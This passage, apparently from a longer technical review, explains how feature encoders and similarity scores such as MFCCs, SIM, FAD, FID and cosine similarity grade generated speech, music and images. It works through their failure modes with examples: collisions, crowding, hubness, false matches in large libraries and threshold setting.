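Coefficients with small n measure broad slopes and humps, and those with large n measure rapid ups and downs. With four filters, for example, log outputs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 (a steady fall) give c[1] = 3.15 and c[3] = 0.22, while 3, 2, 3 and 2 (a zigzag) give c[1] = 0.54 and c[3] = 1.31. Turning up the volume adds the same amount to every log output, which changes only c[0] because the other waves each sum to zero. The usual feature vector takes the first 12 coefficients after c[0], so it doesn't reflect overall loudness unless the developer adds a separate measure of energy.

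Keeping only the low coefficients also removes most of the pitch. A vowel begins as pulses from the vocal cords, whose spectrum is a comb of evenly spaced peaks, and the spacing determines the pitch. The throat, tongue and lips then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, which gives the comb a smooth outline called the envelope. The envelope largely determines which vowel a listener hears. The comb and envelope are multiplied in the power spectrum, so they add in its logarithm. The envelope varies slowly with frequency and ends up in the low coefficients, while the comb ends up in the high ones, which the procedure discards. A little pitch can survive because the lowest filters are narrow enough for one peak of a high voice to dominate a filter. Even so, comparing MFCCs is a poor way to check whether a singer hit the right notes or a speaker's voice rose at the end of a question.

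That suits a speech recogniser, and Shimodaira and Bell say a recogniser's features should also be robust to differences between speakers. A grader that checks a cloned voice needs features that are sensitive to those differences. MFCCs contain information about the speaker, since the envelope depends on the size and shape of the vocal tract, but the same 12 numbers also depend on which sound the speaker is making.

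Aalto University's chapter calls the mel scale "not a well-motivated choice", because the scale describes perceived pitch and a model of the inner ear would be a more natural basis. According to the chapter, nobody fully understands why MFCCs work well.

### What averaging over time loses

A three-second recording gives about 300 vectors of 12 numbers each. Averaging them is the simplest way to get one vector for the whole recording, but it discards their order.

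Averaging the frame vectors discards their order, so a sentence played backwards has almost the same average as the original. Reversing the samples in a frame changes only its phase, so the power spectrum and the MFCCs stay the same. The reversed recording therefore has nearly the same frame vectors in the opposite order, with small differences because the frame boundaries fall in slightly different places. If one coefficient runs 2, 5, 11 in the original, it runs 11, 5, 2 in the reversal, and both average 6, as does a steady hum at 6, 6, 6. The averaged vectors of the original and the reversal have a cosine similarity close to 1, although the reversal is gibberish.

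Adding the standard deviation of each coefficient would separate the hum from the speech, but not the speech from its reversal. A less obvious failure concerns delta features, which speech recognisers add to describe change over time. The simplest version is

d(t) = (c(t + 1) − c(t − 1)) / 2.

Playing the recording backwards flips the sign of every delta, but this change almost disappears when a grader averages them. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving roughly the difference between the end of the recording and its start, divided by the number of frames. Over 300 frames that is close to zero in either direction. The standard deviation of the deltas is also the same in both directions, because flipping every sign doesn't change it.

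Averaging also rules out a standard correction for differences between microphones. A microphone that favours some frequencies multiplies each filter's output by a roughly fixed factor, which adds a constant to each MFCC in every frame. Speech recognisers remove this constant by subtracting each coefficient's average over the recording. A grader that did this before averaging would get a vector of zeros for every recording, so the microphone remains a nuisance factor in averaged MFCCs. Background noise is even harder to remove, and Shimodaira and Bell warn that MFCCs are not robust against it.

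### Mel-cepstral distortion and time warping

A grader can keep the order by comparing recordings frame by frame. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) does this for a generated sentence and a real recording of the same sentence. For one pair of frames it is

MCD = (10 / ln 10) √( 2 Σₙ (cₙ − c′ₙ)² ),

where cₙ and c′ₙ are the coefficients of the two frames and the sum normally leaves out c₀. If two coefficients differ by 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest agree, the squared differences add up to 0.25. Doubling that and taking the square root gives 0.707, and multiplying by 10/ln 10, or 4.343, gives about 3.07 decibels. The score for a recording is the average over its frames, and lower is better.

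The constants make the result a difference in decibels between two smoothed spectra. Suppose the coefficients are scaled so that a difference of δₙ in the nth coefficient adds δₙ cos(nω) to the natural logarithm of the amplitude, where ω runs from 0 to π along the mel axis. A squared cosine averages ½ and the cross terms average zero, so the mean squared difference is ½Σδₙ². An amplitude in decibels is 20/ln 10 times its natural logarithm, so the root-mean-square difference in decibels is (20/ln 10)√(½Σδₙ²), which equals (10/ln 10)√(2Σδₙ²). The cosine sum given earlier must be divided by the number of filters to have this scale. Software packages scale their MFCCs differently, so two packages can give different distortions for the same pair of recordings.

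Frame-by-frame comparison fails if one speaker is slower than the other, because frame 100 may belong to a different word in each recording. Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns the recordings first. It looks for the cheapest way to walk through both from start to finish, where each step moves forward one frame in either recording or in both. If d(i, j) is the distance between frame i of the reference and frame j of the output, the lowest total cost of reaching that pair is

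D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) }.

Suppose each frame is a single number. The reference is 1, 5, 2, and the output is 1, 1, 4, 2, which holds the first sound for one extra frame. The table gives D for every pair.

| Reference frame | Output: 1 | Output: 1 | Output: 4 | Output: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

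The bottom-right entry is the total cost, 1, which comes entirely from matching the 5 with the 4. Comparing the first three frames in order gives 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, with one frame left over. Playing the output backwards gives 2, 4, 1, 1, which has the same average but a total cost of 4 under the best alignment.

Time warping hides differences in timing, including some that matter. A sentence with a long drawl in the middle can align almost perfectly with a brisk one. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate text-to-speech systems, describes a related problem with a common intonation score. The score measures the difference between two pitch curves after time warping, so it includes the pitch that MFCCs discard, but it ignores rhythm, stress and intensity.

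Warping is also slow for searching a large library. Two three-second recordings have 90,000 pairs of frames to compare, while two pooled vectors need one comparison. And MCD needs a reference recording of the same words, but a developer who clones a voice usually wants it to say something the speaker never recorded. The grader therefore needs a vector that depends on the voice and not on the sentence.

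### Speaker networks and SIM

Speaker networks learn to produce such a vector by training to identify who is talking. The x-vector network takes MFCCs or similar features for each frame and passes them through layers that combine each frame with its neighbours. A pooling step then computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the whole recording, and further layers turn these into a score for every speaker in the training set. As with image classifiers, the feature vector comes from a layer before the last. Pooling ignores order, as averaging MFCCs does, but each position being pooled already describes a short sequence of sounds, so playing the recording backwards can change the vector.

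ECAPA-TDNN keeps this design but refines the pooling by learning how much weight to give each frame in each channel, so a clear vowel can count for more than a pause. It also uses the margin loss that ArcFace uses for faces, which pulls the embeddings of one speaker's recordings into a narrow cone.

WavLM, a larger network from Microsoft, first learns from speech without speaker labels. It learns to predict the sounds in hidden stretches of a recording, sometimes with noise or a second voice mixed in. For speaker recognition, developers feed a weighted combination of its layers' outputs into a network like ECAPA-TDNN, which they train to tell speakers apart. According to Yang and colleagues, this WavLM-based encoder is the common choice for computing speaker similarity (SIM).

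Researchers differ on which version of the reference recording SIM should use. Some speech generators compress the reference and rebuild it before using it. SIM-o compares the output with the original recording, and SIM-r compares it with the rebuilt one. SIM-r doesn't count damage from the rebuilding, so Yang and colleagues consider its scores not comparable between systems that rebuild recordings in different ways.

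Even SIM-o has two versions when a system has to continue a recording from its first three seconds. One compares those three seconds with the new speech alone. The other compares the complete real recording with the complete output, including the three real seconds at its start. In a test case from Yang and colleagues, the first version gave 0.754 and the second 0.905. A higher score from the second is expected, because both recordings start with the same three seconds. The difference of 0.151 is larger than the full range of scores, 0.660 to 0.762, that *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* lists for systems on one English test set.

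Five systems in the same list have scores in both English and Mandarin without the paper's proposed changes, and all five score 0.03 to 0.09 higher in Mandarin. They may clone Mandarin speakers better, but the recordings or the encoder could also produce this pattern, and SIM alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The objection to SIM's training task

Yang and colleagues' deeper objection is that networks trained to tell speakers apart are not trained to measure degrees of likeness. Suppose the training set contains Anna, her sister Beth, and Carl. The loss rises whenever one of Anna's recordings is too close to Beth's direction or to Carl's. The training data doesn't record that Beth sounds much more like Anna than Carl does. The network may still place the sisters near each other because their voices are hard to separate, but the loss penalizes that closeness. Training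 also pulls recordings of Anna with a heavy cold towards recordings of her in good health, although a listener comparing the two would notice the difference.

The objection is strong against reading SIM as a scale, because nothing in training makes a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 correspond to the same audible improvement as a rise from 0.80 to 0.85, or to any audible improvement at all. It is weaker against using SIM to spot a clone that sounds like somebody else, which is close to the task the network learned. We need listening tests, not the training objective, to tell whether SIM at least ranks clones in the order that listeners would.

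Yang and colleagues add that above a certain SIM score, listeners can hear little improvement from further gains. They cite an analysis of a 2016 voice conversion contest. ECAPA-TDNN dates from 2020, so that analysis can't show where the threshold is for current encoders.

They also report that speaker vectors change with the recording channel, background noise and even the sounds being spoken, which makes scores unstable. Speaker-recognition systems work less well for some groups of people than for others, and this bias carries over into SIM. Yang and colleagues recommend using multilingual speaker networks in place of English-centred ones, because the latter may not work equally well across languages and accents.

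### Encoders for emotion, sound and music

A speaker network should give angry and cheerful recordings of the same person nearly the same vector, so it can't check whether a generated voice has the right emotion. Emotion2vec is an encoder designed to represent emotion. Like DINO for images, it trains a student network to match a teacher network. The student receives emotional speech with parts hidden, while the teacher receives the complete recording. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's features both at each moment and averaged over the utterance. A grader can use cosine similarity to compare the emotion2vec vectors of a generated sentence and a reference recording of the intended emotion.

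This training uses no emotion labels, so nothing in it forces the vector to ignore the speaker or the words. Labels would help only partly. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed list of emotions or scale of intensity, and that the usual datasets mostly give each recording a single category. Like a speaker network, a network trained on those categories isn't trained to distinguish recordings that share a label, and "angry" covers both mild irritation and fury.

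For sound effects and music, VGGish is the older standard. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an image network adapted to classify the sound of YouTube videos into more than 3,000 classes. Its input is about one second of audio, split into 96 frames of 64 log mel values each, which are computed like MFCCs but without the cosine transform. The feature vector is the 128 numbers from the layer just before classification. CLAP applies CLIP's method to recordings and their captions.

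In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) compared these with other encoders on MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second clips with written descriptions. For each encoder, they scored every clip by its distance from a reference set of music and listened to the five most distant.

| Encoder | Training task | Vector size | Clips it placed furthest away |
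|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | Name the sounds in a clip | 128 | Bagpipes, in four cases out of five |
| CLAP (LAION version) | Match recordings with captions | 512 | Included field recordings, speech and simple synthesizer lines |
| MERT | Predict hidden parts of music | 768 | Synthetic tones that hardly change |
| EnCodec | Compress audio and rebuild it | 128 | Heavy distortion or clipping |

The results fit the tasks the encoders were trained on. EnCodec has to rebuild the sound, so damage to the sound moves its vectors a long way. For the bagpipes, Gui and colleagues suggest that VGGish may give an unusual vector to any class that is very easy to recognise. In a separate study of sound classification, bagpipes were the easiest of 527 classes. A grader that used VGGish to judge quality would then give good bagpipe playing a low score. Five clips per encoder is a small sample, and Gui and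 colleagues call these findings anecdotal.

### Fréchet audio distance

The Fréchet audio distance (FAD) applies the FID formula to audio vectors. Kilgour and colleagues proposed it for judging programs that clean up noisy music recordings. Waveform comparisons had penalised cleaned-up music for differing from the original even when it sounded more like a studio recording. FAD needs no original, only a large collection of clean music. Kilgour and colleagues used 540 hours and took a one-second window every half second, so each song contributed many vectors. Undamaged music from outside that collection scored 0.2.

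Researchers worried that VGGish might miss some kinds of damage, because its input has no phase and only coarse frequency bands. To test this, they removed the phase from music and rebuilt it with Griffin-Lim, an algorithm that improves its estimate of the missing phase with each round. The FAD was 2.4 after 5 rounds and had levelled off at about 0.31 after 500. VGGish could detect the poor phase estimates because when overlapping frames in the rebuilt waveform are inconsistent, its power spectra change too. VGGish would not detect a phase change that leaves every power spectrum the same, such as a short delay to a steady tone.

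A bigger limitation is that the mean and covariance don't depend on the order of the windows. If someone cut every song into ten-second sections and shuffled them, only the few windows that straddle a join would change. FAD with one-second windows is therefore a poor measure of whether a song has a sensible structure.

Gui and colleagues also used FAD to score individual songs by comparing each song's windows with the reference collection. FID can't score single images this way because an image gives only one Inception vector. Scores for short clips are rough, because a ten-second clip split into windows of about a second gives only around ten VGGish vectors, far too few to estimate a 128-by-128 covariance matrix reliably.

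A low FAD implies good quality only if the reference audio is good. Many studies of music generators use MusicCaps as the reference set. When Gui and colleagues had GPT-4 read its captions, 39% described poor recording quality, 1% described high quality, and most of the rest didn't mention recording quality. Some of the clips were tutorials about music. A generator could lower its FAD against such a set by producing worse-sounding audio.

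### Why researchers use these scores anyway

Listening tests are slow. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance* tests F5-TTS at many settings. Each one tested on LibriSpeech, a collection of read English speech, required 3,381 recordings (1,127 sentences, each generated three times). Gui and colleagues' listeners took about an hour to rate 300 short clips. At that pace, one listener would need more than 11 hours for a single setting. A speaker network can score all the settings without listeners.

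The scores are also repeatable. The same encoder always gives the same recordings the same score, while Yang and colleagues say human ratings shift with factors such as mood, playback equipment and the other clips in a test. They consider ratings from separate listening tests impossible to compare, so a researcher ranking a new system against an old one must have the same listeners rate both. With SIM, the researcher can compare the new system's score with the old system's published score.

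That comparison works only if both studies used the same encoder, test sentences and version of SIM. Yang and colleagues note that most text-to-speech studies don't release the list of reference recordings they used, and outsiders need those recordings to compute SIM. FAD scores also depend on the encoder, as well as on the reference collection and the number of samples. Gui and colleagues found that papers introducing music generators, including MusicLM and MusicGen, typically didn't disclose the sample size or the evaluation data.

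## Errors that follow from the mathematics

Some errors would remain no matter how well a developer trained the encoder. They arise because the encoder represents a picture or recording as a short list of numbers, and because a grader makes very many comparisons.

### Collisions

An uncompressed colour picture 224 pixels square takes about 1.2 million bits to store, while a feature vector of 512 32-bit numbers takes 16,384. There are far more possible pictures than possible vectors, so an encoder must give many different pictures the same vector. Most of those pictures look like random noise and cause no problems. Problems arise when inputs that a person can easily tell apart get the same or nearly the same vector. For example, a recording of a sentence and the same recording played backwards have almost the same MFCCs when averaged over time.

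Suppose an encoder turns three measurements (a, b, c) into two, (a + b, c). The inputs (3, 1, 5) and (1, 3, 5) both become (4, 5), so their cosine similarity is 1 and their distance is 0. Adding references, changing the distance formula or raising the threshold won't separate them, because every later step receives the same two numbers. Two images or recordings can therefore get a perfect score and still differ in a property the encoder discards, so checking that property requires a different encoder.

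Two different vectors do prove that the inputs differ, because a fixed encoder always gives identical inputs identical vectors. However, the inputs may differ only in a nuisance factor.

Set-level scores can also be zero for two different distributions. Suppose the references' values on one feature follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator produces only two pictures, with values −1 and +1, each half the time. Its outputs also have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet formula gives a distance of 0. The true squared distance, from pairing negative references with −1 and positive ones with +1, is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40. KID's cubic kernel also gives 0, while a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives about 0.04.

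More features offer only limited protection. An Inception vector has 2,048 features, and 2,049 suitably chosen vectors can match any mean and covariance exactly. A generator that produced only 2,049 different pictures could in principle get a perfect FID, although pictures with the necessary vectors may not exist.

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it can be zero for distributions that differ in other ways. Jayasumana and colleagues demonstrated this with distributions made of four round clouds. As they moved the clouds apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed, the Fréchet distance stayed at zero, but a kernel distance rose steadily. They also ran three tests of normality on the Inception vectors of 30,000 photographs, and all three firmly rejected a normal distribution. CLIP vectors failed the tests too. With that many photographs, such tests can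 detect even slight departures from normality, so these results don't show how large the error in a typical FID is.

*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by using the sliced Wasserstein distance. This method projects both collections onto a random direction, which leaves one number per image, then sorts the two lists, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. The score is the average over many random directions. For the generator with two pictures, this recovers the 0.40. Like every set-level distance, the sliced Wasserstein distance cannot detect collisions in the encoder, so it would not change if a generator replaced every picture with another that had the same vector.

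### Crowding

Vectors can also differ and still have a cosine similarity close to 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, because they share a large first entry. If every vector in a collection consists of a shared part of length 10 plus a perpendicular part of length 1, all the cosines lie between 0.98 and 1, and even a threshold of 0.97 would pass every pair. Researchers have found this kind of crowding in the vectors of the emotion encoder emotion2vec, for example.

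A network's design alone can cause some crowding among its vectors. The entries of an Inception vector are averages of values that are never negative, so the cosine between two such vectors cannot be below 0. If the entries are independent and each has a standard deviation equal to its mean, two unrelated pictures have a cosine of about 0.5.

A common remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average vector before computing the cosine. For example, the average of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. This example exaggerates the benefit, because subtracting the average of any two different vectors leaves them pointing in opposite directions. In practice, the average has to come from a large background collection. If that collection contains only recordings of one narrator, subtracting its average removes what the recordings share,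 including her voice.

Centring can also change which reference is nearest. Suppose the background average is (10, 0) and the output is (10, 1). The reference (12, 1.2) points in the same direction as the output, so its cosine is 1, while the reference (10, 0.5) scores 0.999. After centring, the first reference becomes (2, 1.2) and scores 0.51, while the second becomes (0, 0.5) and scores 1. Which order is right depends on whether the shared part carries anything the grader should judge, which mathematics alone can't settle. Centring also leaves little of any vector close to the average, so a small amount of noise can turn what remains in any direction.

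### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

Crowding compresses the scale of cosine similarity, and in some models training doesn't determine the cosine at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a type of recommender system that predicts a user's interest in an item as the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. Multiplying one entry of every item vector by 3 and dividing the same entry of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

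| Item vectors | User vector | Predictions | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0.8 |
| (⅓, 1) and (⅓, −1) | (9, 1) | 4 and 2 | −0.8 |

Developers penalise large numbers during training to prevent overfitting, and what the penalty applies to determines whether training favours one of these rows. If it applies only to the predictions, all three rows are equally good solutions. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, it fixes the scaling, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scaling gives the best measure of similarity.

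In a simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were alike.

These proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them. However, the same algebra applies to the last step of an image classifier such as Inception, where a linear layer turns the feature vector into class scores. Doubling one channel of the vector and halving the weights applied to it leaves every class score unchanged. The network can double the channel by doubling the weights of the filter that produces it, so its classifications don't determine the relative sizes of the channels. The same objection applies to the audio classifier VGGish, whose vector also comes from just before the classification layer.

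CLIP and ArcFace are different because their training losses contain the cosine itself, so stretching an entry would change the loss. Bouhsine (2026) makes this reply to Steck and colleagues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, and argues that the problem is failing to normalise vectors during training. The reply also applies to speaker networks that use ArcFace's margin loss, such as ECAPA-TDNN. Normalising after training doesn't help, since the stretched vectors in the table give cosines of 0.8 and −0.8 whether or not a grader first rescales them to length 1.

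Bouhsine's proof has a gap because stretching one entry of a vector can offset shrinking another. The unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first entries by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but now have a cosine of 0.5. Both lengths stay the same because the two original vectors have the same squared entries. In a large and varied collection of vectors, no such rescaling keeps every length at 1, so the conclusion should hold for CLIP and ArcFace in practice.

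Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance wouldn't fix an Inception-based grader, because stretching an entry of the embedding also changes Euclidean distances and the FID. Everyone who downloads the same trained network gets the same scaling, so the scores aren't random. That scaling may work well, but the training task doesn't guarantee it, so it has to be tested.

### Hubs

In high-dimensional spaces, some items lie near a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović studied this effect, which they call hubness, in *Hubs in Space* (2010) by counting how often each item appears among the k nearest neighbours of the rest. The average count is always k, because every item has exactly k nearest neighbours, but in high dimensions a few items, the hubs, have counts far above k, and many have a count of zero.

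Two dimensions leave little room for this. On a flat sheet, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most six others, and the limit rises steeply as dimensions are added. The squared distance between two vectors also shows which items benefit:

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y.

Suppose each vector has 512 independent entries from a standard normal distribution. The squared length ‖y‖² averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, while 2x·y averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 45. The dot product changes with the query x, so it sometimes raises y's rank and sometimes lowers it, but the length of y is the same for every query. An item with a squared length of 448 therefore has a squared distance to queries that is, on average, 64 smaller than that of an item with the average squared length, so it keeps appearing among the nearest neighbours.

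An unrelated output near the centre can even look closer to the references than they are to each other. If the references are perpendicular vectors of length 1, each is about 1.41 from the others, but the origin is only 1 from all of them. If a precision score is based on spheres around the references, the origin would fall inside every sphere. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (*GICDM*, 2026) built two collections that never overlap and found that, in high dimensions, all the standard scores of this type wrongly reported some overlap.

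High dimension alone doesn't produce hubs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have none. Salvy and colleagues favour uneven density as the explanation. An item's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where items are more densely packed, so items in dense regions appear as neighbours disproportionately often. A larger sample doesn't remove the hubs, because the uneven density is a property of the data. Deleting the hubs doesn't help, since the next most central items take their place.

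Salvy and colleagues also measured hubs in encoders that graders use, by counting how often each item appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other items. With little hubness, the top 1% of items would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average, and under 1% of items would never appear. For photographs of bedrooms encoded with Inception, the top 1% appeared 12.9 times as often as the average, and 28% of the photographs never appeared. DINOv2 was the least affected image encoder, but even in its best case, on ImageNet, the figures were 4.4 times and 10%. For music encoded with CLAP, they were 4.9 times and 9%.

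A hub in the reference library causes false matches with many unrelated outputs. An item that is no other item's neighbour causes missed matches, because an output that resembles it may lie closer to a hub. An exact copy is still at distance 0 from its original, so these errors mainly affect looser kinds of likeness.

### Hubs in music similarity

Researchers found hubs in music before they had a general theory of them. In *Improving Timbre Similarity*, Aucouturier and Pachet (2004) compared songs by their overall sound. They computed MFCCs for every frame of a song and modeled the frames as a mixture of Gaussian distributions. This keeps more information than an average but still discards the order of the frames.

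Researchers tested the method on 350 songs by 37 artists, chosen so that the songs in each artist's group sounded alike. For a song in a group of ten, the score was the share of its ten nearest neighbours that came from the same group. Tuning the method to use 20 coefficients and 50 clouds per song raised the average score from 0.48 to 0.63. After testing many variants, including techniques from speech recognition, they concluded that this approach has a ceiling of about 0.65.

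The ceiling is evidence that further tuning of the same kind had stopped helping, but it doesn't mean that a third of the matches sounded wrong. The test counted a jazz piano solo matched with a Beethoven sonata as an error even if the two sounded alike, and Aucouturier and Pachet acknowledge that it understates quality for this reason.

In *A scale-free distribution of false positives* (2007), the same researchers found that the errors kept involving the same songs. Joni Mitchell's "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter" was among the ten nearest neighbours of 57 of the 350 songs, while the average song was among those of ten. In a collection of 15,460 songs, a song by the French rock band Noir Désir was among the 100 nearest neighbours of 4,090 others, more than a quarter of the collection. The researchers didn't ask listeners to rate these matches, but it is hard to believe that one rock song resembles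 a quarter of such a varied collection.

Adding delta features or modelling how the sound changes over time didn't remove the hubs. The method did affect which songs became hubs, so a second method may catch some of the first one's false matches.

### Correcting for hubs

Most corrections use the fact that a hub appears in many songs' neighbour lists, but few of those songs appear in its own. *Content-driven Music Recommendation* (2021) describes mutual proximity as accepting two songs as neighbours only if each appears in the other's list. The Noir Désir song appeared in 4,090 lists, but its own list had only 100 places, so this rule would keep at most 100 of those matches.

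Local scaling adjusts the distances instead. If d is the distance between two items, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their average distances to their own nearest neighbours, the corrected distance is proportional to

d / √(μ₁μ₂).

Suppose an output has μ = 4. It is at distance 4 from a hub in a dense region, where μ = 2, and at distance 5 from a better match in a sparse region, where μ = 5. The corrected distances are 4/√8 = 1.41 and 5/√20 = 1.12, so the better match is now nearer. Pizzi and colleagues apply a similar principle to copy detection by lowering the scores of images that resemble a background collection.

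Salvy and colleagues compared several corrections across combinations of encoder and dataset. The average results for five nearest neighbours were as follows.

| Correction | Frequency of the top 1% of items, relative to the average | Items that are nobody's neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Rescale vectors to length 1 | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling, applied once (NICDM) | 3.1 | 3% |
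| Local scaling, repeated (ICDM) | 1.7 | 0% |

Rescaling to length 1 is what cosine similarity does, so using cosine reduces hubness but leaves much of it in place.

These corrections start from a fixed collection, but a grader also has to score new outputs. Scaling an output as if it were a real image can pull a bad output towards the references. Salvy and colleagues' method, GICDM, therefore computes each output's scaling from the references alone and rejects outputs whose scaling doesn't fit their neighbours'. With GICDM, their best realism score passed 23 of 30 artificial tests, up from 18. The method works only with scores that a few unusual references can't distort.

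### Large libraries

Even a very low false-match rate adds up over a large library. Suppose an innocent output has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely matching any one reference, and the library holds 100,000 references. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37,

so the grader flags about 63% of innocent outputs. The result depends heavily on the size of the library.

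| References in the library | Innocent outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

If a system compares each output with 100,000 references, the chance of a false match with each reference must be about 1 in 10 million for the system to flag only 1% of innocent outputs. The false-match rate for a single comparison is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also consider the size of the library.

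Real comparisons aren't independent. In the 100,000-reference example, innocent outputs still average one false match each, but a few outputs may account for most of the matches. If each flagged output matched 20 references on average, only 5% of innocent outputs would be flagged. Aucouturier and Pachet compare hub songs to the "wolves" of speaker recognition, people who are unusually good at passing for others. A generated voice like that could match hundreds of references even if most voices matched none.

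False matches can also be concentrated in a few hub references. Suppose ten references each falsely match 10% of innocent outputs, and the other 99,990 never do. The average false-match rate per reference is still 1 in 100,000, and if the matches are independent, the grader still flags 65% of innocent outputs. But this is far easier to fix, because the developer has only ten references to correct. A developer should therefore measure the share of innocent outputs flagged by the complete library, and check which outputs and references account for the flags.

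### Rare violations

Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 violates a rule against copying, and the grader detects 95% of violations and flags 1% of compliant outputs. In a million outputs there are 100 violations, and the grader detects 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 compliant outputs. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

Better detection barely changes this. Even if the grader caught all 100 violations, only 0.99% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of the flags to be right, the grader would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 non-violating outputs.

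A grader like this can still be useful as a first filter. It leaves reviewers with about 1% of the outputs, and violations are 94 times as common among them as in the original million. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take about 84 hours. But if each output came from a different person, automatically blocking every flagged output would punish more than 100 innocent users for each guilty one.

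A second grader with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to about 47% if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. Two encoders that respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as a plain white background, tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain could be much smaller.

### Small samples and the Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance has a bias that depends on the number of outputs. If two collections of n images come from the same distribution, the true distance is 0, but their sample means will differ by chance. The formula squares these differences, so they can't cancel out. For a feature with variance σ², the difference between the means alone adds 2σ²/n on average, and the distance sums this error over all 2,048 features of an Inception vector.

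A sample of 1,000 vectors also distorts the covariance matrix. The vectors can vary in at most 999 of the embedding's 2,048 independent directions, so the matrix shows no spread in the other 1,049, however varied the generator's full output is. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID.

The bias can change rankings because it differs between generators. Gui and colleagues found that FAD falls at different rates for different music generators as the number of samples grows, and that the rate also depends on the encoder. Suppose generator A has a true score of 10 and a bias of 20,000/n, where n is the number of samples, while generator B has a true score of 11 and a bias of 5,000/n. Lower scores are better. With 5,000 samples, A scores 14 and B scores 12, so B wrongly ranks first. With 50,000, A scores 10.4 and B scores 11.1, so the ranking is correct.

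To correct for this, Gui and colleagues compute the score at several sample sizes, fit a straight line to the scores against 1/n, and extrapolate to an infinite sample. For generator A, the line through the scores of 14 and 10.4 reaches 10 when 1/n is zero. This removes only the error from limited sampling. In Jayasumana and colleagues' test with four clouds, an extrapolated Fréchet distance also stayed at 0.

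### Setting a threshold

Developers should set the similarity threshold using pairs already known to match or not match. The matching pairs should vary in every irrelevant factor likely to come up in grading, such as a dog's pose or the use of a cheap microphone to record a voice. The non-matching pairs should include hard cases, such as two dogs of the same breed in the same garden, or two sisters reading the same page.

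Testing a grader on random non-matches makes it look much better than it is. Suppose the similarities between random pairs of voices follow a bell curve with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.05. A threshold of 0.50 is four standard deviations above the mean, so about 1 random pair in 30,000 would pass. If pairs of sisters average 0.50, half of them would pass the same threshold.

The choice also depends on how common violations are and what each error costs. Flagging an output is worthwhile if

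Flagging an output with a given similarity score does less expected harm than passing it when (frequency of the score among violations) / (frequency of the score among innocent outputs) > (innocent outputs per violation) × (harm from a false alarm) / (harm from a miss).

If 1 in 10,000 outputs is a violation and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, flagging an output is justified only if its score is at least 9,999 times as common among violations as among other outputs. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio of about 10 is enough.

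Confirming a very low error rate requires a very large test. If the true false-match rate were 1 in 100,000, a test of 300,000 independent non-matches would still show no false matches about 5% of the time. A developer therefore needs roughly that many independent comparisons without a false match to claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. A thousand recordings by different speakers give 499,500 pairs, but these aren't independent, because one unusual voice appears in 999 of them. The developer should also check the error rates on examples that weren't used to choose the threshold.

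A threshold tuned for one encoder doesn't carry over to another. Crowding can put nearly all of one encoder's scores above 0.98, while another spreads the same pairs from 0 to 1. Even after converting between the two scales, the encoders may rank the pairs differently, so thresholds that pass 5% of pairs with each encoder might pass different pairs. The developer must recalibrate the threshold after changing the encoder, centring the vectors, correcting for hubs, enlarging the library or changing how the grader combines several references.

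## Controlled tests that change one property at a time

Mathematics can show that an error is possible, but researchers need experiments to find out whether a particular encoder makes it. They change one property of an image or recording, keep everything else fixed, and measure how much the score changes. The score should change if the grader is meant to judge that property and stay the same if the property is a nuisance factor.

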